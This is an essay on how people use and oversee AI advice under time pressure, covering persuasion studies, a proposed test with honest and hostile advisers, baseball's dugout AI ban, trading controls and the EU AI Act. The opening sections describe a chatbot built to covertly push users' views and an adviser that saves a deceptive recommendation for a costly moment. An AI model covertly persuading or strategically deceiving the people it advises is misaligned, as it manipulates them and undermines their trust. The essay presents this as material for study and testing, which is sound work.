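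*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which covert persuasion was much less effective. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

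Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert argument had a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the topic seldom came up. The covert chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because users whose conversations had more openings for the topic got more than twice as many of these arguments and weren't persuaded any more than the rest. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Some users seem to have noticed, as they rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

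### What carries over to a timed decision

The weakness of covert persuasion should give a trading firm little reassurance. A chatbot can argue about basic income only after someone mentions the economy, but a trading adviser can try to persuade the trader every time it recommends an order. The trader expects it to argue for something, so a biased argument wouldn't stand out as a change of subject.

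The results on open persuasion also need adjusting. A coach with 40 seconds can't read a 294-word message, because that takes more than a minute at an ordinary reading speed. A limit of one or two sentences would remove much of the AI's advantage in volume, but the adviser could still do harm, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. A trader who consults a chatbot before the market opens has no such protection unless the firm limits the length of the chatbot's answers.

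Persuasion fades over months, which is too late to help someone who has to act at once. A trader who changes his mind a week later has already bought the shares. A small shift in belief can also matter more in a decision than in an opinion poll. If a coach thinks a fourth-down try has a 38% chance of success and needs 40% to be worthwhile, an argument that raises his estimate by three points changes his decision.

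On the other hand, experts know far more about their own decisions than most people do about the policies in these experiments, and they can often check advice against a record. But knowledge may help only a little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Neither study asked trained people to choose a move, a play or a trade, so an employer has to test its own experts.

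A team should test its coaches with the adviser they actually use, because a coach who resisted last season's model may not resist its replacement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. They found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

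### A test protocol

The test needs to separate the quality of the advice from the quality of the argument. A trainer starts with balanced positions that have a clear right answer, such as chess positions where the best move is at least a pawn better than a tempting alternative. The trainer prepares one good and one bad recommendation for each position, then randomly chooses which one the player sees.

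Each recommendation then needs two arguments. The plain one gives the move and the main reason. The fluent one makes the same factual claims at the same length, but in confident, polished language. A strong player who isn't taking part should check that both versions contain the same facts, because otherwise the test would confuse the effect of style with the effect of information. The trainer should test the amount of information separately, by comparing arguments that make two claims with arguments that make ten.

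The player records a first move, reads the recommendation, and either keeps that move or switches to the recommended one. As with the reliance rates, cases of good advice count only when the first move was wrong, and cases of bad advice only when it was right. Half of the positions have the real time limit, and the rest have none. Each player sees a position only once, and different players see different versions of it.

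The results might look like this. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, plain argument | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| No clock, fluent argument | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Clock, plain argument | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Clock, fluent argument | 80% | 65% | 15 points |

When the argument is fluent, these players accept more good advice, but the increase in bad advice is larger, especially under time pressure. Fluency therefore makes them worse at telling good advice from bad. Their trainer should remove fluent arguments from anything they read during a game, but could keep them for study afterwards if the players find them helpful.

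Reliably detecting a rise from 25% to 50% takes about 55 counted decisions for each combination of advice type, argument type and time condition. There are two of each, so the test needs 440 decisions. Eleven players could supply 40 each, but they would have to solve more than 40 positions because some first moves won't count. The trainer should also add some players, since decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

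A second part of the test measures the effect of earned trust. The adviser gives some players three good recommendations and others 30, then gives one very bad one at a point the player can't predict. If many more of the second group accept it, a long good record has weakened their checking. Following the bad recommendation should do the player a lot of harm, because a sensible deceiver would save its lie for an important moment.

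As in practice with planted errors, players should know beforehand how often the adviser is hostile, and some sessions should have only honest advice. After each session, players estimate the probability that the adviser was honest. Comparing these estimates with the advice they accepted can reveal players like Alex, who did well while trusting the wrong person, or Max, who followed a man he believed was lying.

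The trainer also needs results without any adviser. Suppose players solve 50% of the positions alone, 70% with an honest adviser and 35% with a hostile one. If they behave the same way whatever the odds, advice helps when

*q* × 70 + (1 − *q*) × 35 > 50,

which means that the adviser must be honest more than 43% of the time. The lower this figure, the better the players can handle an adviser they don't trust. If it rises from 43% to 60% under the clock, they need a more trustworthy adviser for timed decisions than for untimed ones.

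Tests for coaches and traders need different material. A football analyst can use only past decisions where one option was clearly better, because models give conflicting answers on the close ones. A trading firm can rarely say which trade was right, but it can plant a false fact in the argument, such as an outdated price or a merger that never happened, and see whether the trader checks it before placing the simulated order. The firm should restrict access to the arguments that fooled the most people, because Miller and colleagues warn that successful deceptions could be useful to someone who wants to mislead others.

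## How to set rules for advice in a contest

A manager who thinks software is taking over his decisions can switch it off, but if the software is any good, doing so will help his rivals.

Suppose two baseball clubs can each buy a program that recommends when to change pitchers, for $1 million a season. If only one club uses it, that club wins more games and takes $3 million in income from the other. If both use it, the advantages cancel out and each has just spent $1 million. The table shows each club's gain or loss in millions of dollars. (All these figures are invented.)

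| | Club B doesn't use it | Club B uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Club A doesn't use it | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +2 |
| Club A uses it | A: +2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Club A is $2 million better off with the program whatever Club B does, and the same is true for B. So both buy it, and both end up $1 million worse off than if neither had. They could agree to stop using it, but neither can see what is on the other's tablets, and each would gain by breaking the agreement.

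A league can discourage clubs from using a banned AI program by setting a penalty that makes it cost more than it is worth. If cheating gains a club $2 million and the league catches one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be more than $20 million. It may be easier to make the program impossible to use during a game. Either way, a club can give up the advice without expecting to lose by it.

A ban isn't always an improvement, though. Suppose better decisions also make a club's games more enjoyable, which brings each club that uses the program another $2 million. Each club would then gain $1 million by using it, which a ban would take away. A league therefore needs to know whether the advice makes the contest better or only moves wins from one club to another.

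Clubs sometimes give up a technology even when their rivals keep it. Sports Illustrated reports that the Texas Rangers took away their dugout iPads, which hitters had used mostly to study their swings and the opposing pitcher. Their manager, Bruce Bochy, said the tablets were helpful but distracted players from the game. The Rangers apparently expected to play better without them, so they weren't giving up an advantage.

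### Baseball's ban on AI in the dugout

Major League Baseball has long had different rules for the same information depending on whether it is in print or on an electronic device. Fortune (2015) reported that coaches could bring thick books of statistics into the dugout but couldn't look up the same figures online. The league also warned Ned Yost, a manager, about his Apple Watch, but he kept it after pointing out that it worked only as a watch when his phone wasn't nearby.

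The league then began supplying iPads. According to TechRadar's *iPad Pro will be the newest teammate in every MLB dugout*, clubs could load their own reports and statistics before a game but had no internet connection on the field. The league removed video in 2020, after the Houston Astros' sign-stealing scandal, in which the team used a camera to read opposing catchers' signals. It restored video in 2021.

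By 2026 each tablet had three tabs, according to Fox News' *MLB effectively outlaws use of AI on dugout iPads during games*. One held the league's data and video, another held data from the automated ball-strike system, and the third was a custom tab for clubs' own apps. Some clubs used the custom tab to run generative AI. Sam reports that some also entered information from the game in progress so that the model could better predict or recommend the next pitch.

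On 11 June 2026 Morgan Sword, the league's head of baseball operations, sent clubs a memo about the custom tab. *MLB restricts dugout iPad use to prevent use of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes part of the memo, in which he wrote that the tab had come to include recommendations on substitutions, pitches and "other in-game decisions traditionally made by players and coaches". That argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on whether the advice was good or every club could afford it.

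The league cut off access to the tab on 15 July, at the start of the second half of the season. Sword said the delay gave clubs that relied on the tab time to adjust. A league review found that clubs had complied with the regulations, and Engadget's *MLB bans using dugout iPads for AI-powered in-game strategy calls* reports that none will be punished.

The Athletic's estimate of up to a third of the 30 clubs, or about ten, doesn't show how many let a model recommend pitches during a game.

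ESPN reported that Adam Ottavino, a former New York Mets pitcher, said the Mets were the league's main target and their program had cost several hundred thousand dollars. He was repeating what he had heard, and the Mets didn't comment. If he is right about the price, the program cost less than the league's minimum player salary of $780,000. Poorer clubs could have afforded that, although competition might have pushed the price up.

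The ban frustrated some club staff whose job is to find new methods. One senior research official told The Athletic that it had "caused quite the stir". Their complaint is reasonable, since they had built tools that the rules allowed and then lost them mid-season. But another executive supported stopping "the cheating before there's cheating", and the New York Yankees' captain, Aaron Judge, told reporters it was "just crazy" that teams were making decisions with AI.

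### What baseball clubs can still do

The reported restriction applies to the custom tab, not to AI in general. A club can presumably still run a model in the afternoon, have its analysts study the results and give the coaches a printed summary. The analysts can't update the summary from the bench, because league rules keep staff without an on-field role out of the dugout. The restriction seems to have stayed the same for the rest of the season.

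The Miami Marlins show how much advice can still reach a player. Rob Marcello, an assistant pitching coach, reads from a card in the dugout and signals a number for each pitch with his fingers. The catcher looks up the number on his wristband and sends the choice to the pitcher through PitchCom, an electronic transmitter. Fox Sports' *The Future of Baseball* (2026) describes the system a month into the season. *The Marlins called pitches from the dugout* reports that Miami became the first team to do this for all 162 games, so the practice continued after the league cut off the custom tab.

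The finger signals are probably a response to another device rule. When the league approved PitchCom, it allowed only the catcher to send signals with it and banned sending them from the dugout, according to Fox Sports' *Sign of times*. The Marlins' coaches get around this by signaling the catcher by hand. TSN notes that coaches in the dugout can also consult scouting reports and live data on the speed and movement of pitches, which would not fit on a wristband.

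There is no report that generative AI produced Marcello's card. But the Marlins have what their pitching coach, Daniel Moskos, calls a "usage model", and they check how closely their pitches follow it. A card could carry a machine's recommendations as well as a human's.

A pitcher can reject a recommended pitch if he has time. Janson Junk said he had time but rarely used it. Another starter, Eury Pérez, stopped rejecting pitches after a penalty for taking too long. "Sometimes, I think you have to obey the signals," he told Fox Sports. This kind of deference came from the clock and a human adviser, so removing AI from the tablets did not address it.

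The catchers could also lose some skill by relying on the system. Liam Hicks no longer studies opposing hitters as he did in the minor leagues. The club thinks this frees him to work on other things, and he was hitting very well at the time. But he may find it harder to notice when the card is wrong.

Nobody has shown whether the Marlins' system works. In its first month, their pitchers rose from 25th to ninth in the league in earned runs allowed, but a month is short and other things had changed. Their manager, Clayton McCullough, admitted they would never know how the season would have gone without it, but said two more wins would make it worthwhile.

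An effect that small could not be detected in the standings. Suppose an analyst knew which ten clubs had used the custom tab and compared the change in their results after 15 July with the change in the other 20 clubs' results. By the usual formula, this comparison would reliably detect the tab's effect only if the tab added about 14 wins a season. To find out how much the ban hurt clubs, the league would have to score individual decisions, such as pitching changes, against a model that none of the clubs had used.

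### Choosing between a ban, limits, equal access and free use

| Rule | What it protects | How people get round it | Cost in decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on live help (chess) | A test of what players can do alone | Hidden phones, signals from a helper | Large, but the contest is meant to test unaided skill |
| Limits on devices (football, baseball) | The coach's role in deciding | Printed charts, messages from staff | Probably small in situations that staff foresaw, larger in others |
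| Equal access | Competitors with less money | Private data, better training in using the tool | Everyone shares the same errors and has less reason to improve the tool |
| Free use (trading, correspondence chess) | Freedom to find better methods | Little to evade, but rivals' data becomes more valuable to steal | None from the rule itself, though people may follow bad advice |

FIDE, the international chess federation, forbids players to use notes, advice or any other source of information during a game. It also bans electronic devices from the playing area unless the arbiter has approved them, and a player found with an unapproved device normally loses the game. Arbiters can search players and their bags.

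Even a ban this strict is hard to enforce, because a player needs to receive very little information to cheat. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a helper in France followed the games online and texted engine moves to the French team's coach. The coach then signalled the moves to the grandmaster Sébastien Feller by standing behind particular tables. Organisers now often delay the broadcast of moves to make this harder. In 2019 FIDE banned another grandmaster, Igors Rausis, for six years after he was caught using a phone in a toilet during a tournament.

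A cheat may not need to be told the move. Poulidis and colleagues found that expert players get most of the benefit from just a warning that a position is critical, which an accomplice could send with a single cough. Delaying the broadcast by 15 minutes would make most such warnings useless, but it wouldn't stop an accomplice in the hall who has an engine.

American football doesn't try to test what a coach can do alone. The NFL lets teams communicate by radio but cuts the coach's link to the quarterback's helmet when 15 seconds remain on the play clock. The league's AI tools can forecast a play's chance of success but can't suggest which play to call.

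The difference between a forecast and a recommendation can be small. If a dashboard gives one option a 62% chance of winning and another 58%, the coach has a recommendation, whatever the league calls it. Limiting the tool to forecasts makes more difference when a forecast doesn't settle the choice. A coach who sees that a run has a 60% chance of gaining the yard still has to decide whether that is high enough to choose the run over the kick.

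People evade device rules through other channels. The NFL suspended Ray Farmer, the Cleveland Browns' general manager, for four games in 2015 for texting staff on the sideline during games. A printed fourth-down chart is legal, however. It may be as good as live software on an ordinary fourth and one, but it can't account for a quarterback who was injured two minutes ago. The coach has to make that adjustment himself, so limiting him to a printed chart keeps his judgment in use but leads to some errors.

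An equal-access rule would let every team use the same program. Baseball has taken a similar approach with some of its data. Front Office Sports reported that from 2026 the league, instead of individual clubs, would control the tracking technology in minor-league parks and send the results to all 30 clubs. Some clubs and staff feared that this would discourage innovation, since a club can't keep an advantage that it has to share.

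A shared adviser also causes a strategic problem when surprise matters. If both teams have the same program and the same live data, the batting team can see which pitch the program recommends to the pitcher. The program would have to recommend a mixture, such as a fastball 60% of the time and a curve 40%, and let the pitching team draw the pitch at random and in secret. The problem is much smaller in chess, because both players can see the whole board.

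Allowing free use of AI advice makes sense if the aim is better decisions, or if nobody could enforce any other rule. A small league may also allow it as an experiment, as the Pioneer League did when the Oakland Ballers let software manage a game. But spectators may lose interest when software makes most of the choices. Engadget's article argues that replacing human intuition with AI would take the joy out of baseball, and a league that sells tickets has to take that risk seriously even if the software makes better choices.

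### Why a ban wouldn't work in trading

A stock exchange can't ask traders to stop using computers. Programs update the prices of thousands of shares as news arrives, while a person takes about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal. If one country banned automated trading, much of it would move to another. Investors would also lose out, because automated competition has generally made ordinary trades cheaper.

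Competing on speed still produces the result in the two-club table. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief price differences between two investments that track the same American share index. The typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the average profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily on speed and were mostly competing for the same money.

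The paper proposes that exchanges match orders in frequent auctions, perhaps every tenth of a second, instead of one at a time. Orders that arrive in the same interval would then compete on price, so being a millisecond faster would rarely matter. IEX, an American exchange, has a more modest rule that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Both rules reduce the reward for speed without banning automation. Neither gives a person time to judge anything, since even a tenth of a second is shorter than human reaction time.

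### What the law requires of trading firms

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way must have controls that prevent faulty orders and keep their systems within suitable limits. A detailed regulation from 2017 says what this means in practice:

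- Before an order goes out, automatic controls must check its price, value and volume, and limit how many messages the firm sends.
- If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must stop it until a designated member of staff switches it back on.
- The trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
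- The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, a power known as a *kill switch*.

The United States divides similar duties among several bodies. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule of 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. Their surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. FINRA, which supervises brokers, has advised them since 2015 to be able to shut down a faulty algorithm quickly, but this is guidance on good supervision and is less specific than the EU's rule. The futures regulator gives exchanges the main duty to prevent disruption.

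These laws don't cover every kind of advice. If a program only recommends an order and a trader considers it and enters it himself, this is generally not algorithmic trading under EU rules. But a click to approve each order may not be enough to avoid the rules, because they also cover trading with "limited" human intervention, and approving 40 orders a minute looks a lot like that.

### What a person can do in the time available

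On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, switched on new trading software after failing to install it on one of its eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the system sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight didn't treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading started, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. They could have stopped the trading, but they didn't understand what was happening.

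Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second. If an alert had arrived within five seconds and someone had needed another 30 to stop the system, the firm would still have lost about $6 million at that rate. A firm therefore needs an automatic limit on how fast a program can lose money, as well as a kill switch. A firm that can bear a loss of $500,000 and needs 35 seconds to stop a program should not let it lose more than about $14,000 a second.

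Warnings are a poor substitute for such a limit. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The bank's system displayed hundreds of warnings, but most were visible only by scrolling down, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The error was human, but a hurried trader could dismiss warnings about bad AI advice just as easily.

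Stopping a program can also do harm. Suppose it has bought one share and is about to sell a similar one. If someone presses the kill switch between the two trades, the firm is left holding the first share without the sale that would have limited its risk. The EU's rule requires firms to be able to cancel orders that haven't been executed, but not to undo completed trades. Staff should therefore rehearse what to do in the minutes after a shutdown, when they have time to think.

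Most human judgment in fast trading has to come before or after the trading. A person can decide beforehand which markets a program may enter, how much it may lose and what should make it stop, and can review its trades in the evening. During the day, the person's main role is to notice problems that the limits don't cover.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

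The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect by face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires an organisation using any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The high-risk list includes certain uses of AI in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. It doesn't include chess engines, fourth-down models or ordinary trading signals. But it does cover systems that evaluate workers' performance or help decide promotions and dismissals, so a European club might come under Article 14 if it used AI to decide which players to keep.

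The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

A sports league or trading firm could still borrow Article 14's requirements for its own rules. It would need to add a minimum time for people to consider the advice, because Article 14 doesn't specify one, and a coach who sees advice with three seconds left can't make practical use of the right to disregard it.

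### Can a duty to oversee AI make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them.

The rule causes harm by making an unreliable algorithm look safe enough to use. Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that is wrong too often to make decisions alone. The agency satisfies the rule by adding a reviewer who can reject any recommendation, but the reviewer catches few of the algorithm's mistakes. When a mistake hurts somebody, the agency can blame the reviewer for not noticing it.

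Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that oversight is only one of the Act's requirements. Suppliers also have to manage risks, test their systems, keep records and achieve suitable accuracy, so a reviewer isn't supposed to make up for a bad algorithm. Someone must also be able to deal with a case the designers didn't foresee, or switch the system off. Dropping human oversight because people often do it badly would remove these protections too.

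That is a good reason to keep people able to intervene, but it doesn't show that they will catch ordinary errors. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without setting a minimum rate for catching mistakes. A company could meet much of this requirement with a clear interface, a training course and a stop button, and never find out whether its reviewers reject the right recommendations.

The two positions are compatible if organisations have to measure how well oversight works before they count it as a safeguard. In an invented example, an algorithm makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 4% are wrong. In a realistic test with planted errors, reviewers catch 15% of the wrong recommendations and reject 2% of the right ones. If rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a wrong decision, they would prevent 60 errors a year and create 192 new ones. The organisation might still keep a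 reviewer for emergencies, but it couldn't claim that routine review made its decisions more accurate.

Green's objection also applies to baseball's restriction, which gives decisions back to "players and coaches" without ensuring that they exercise any judgment. A manager who reads a pitching change off a card that a model produced at noon may be deferring as much as one who reads it off a tablet. But the card can't reflect anything that has happened since noon, so if the starting pitcher begins to limp in the fifth inning, the manager has to decide for himself what that changes.
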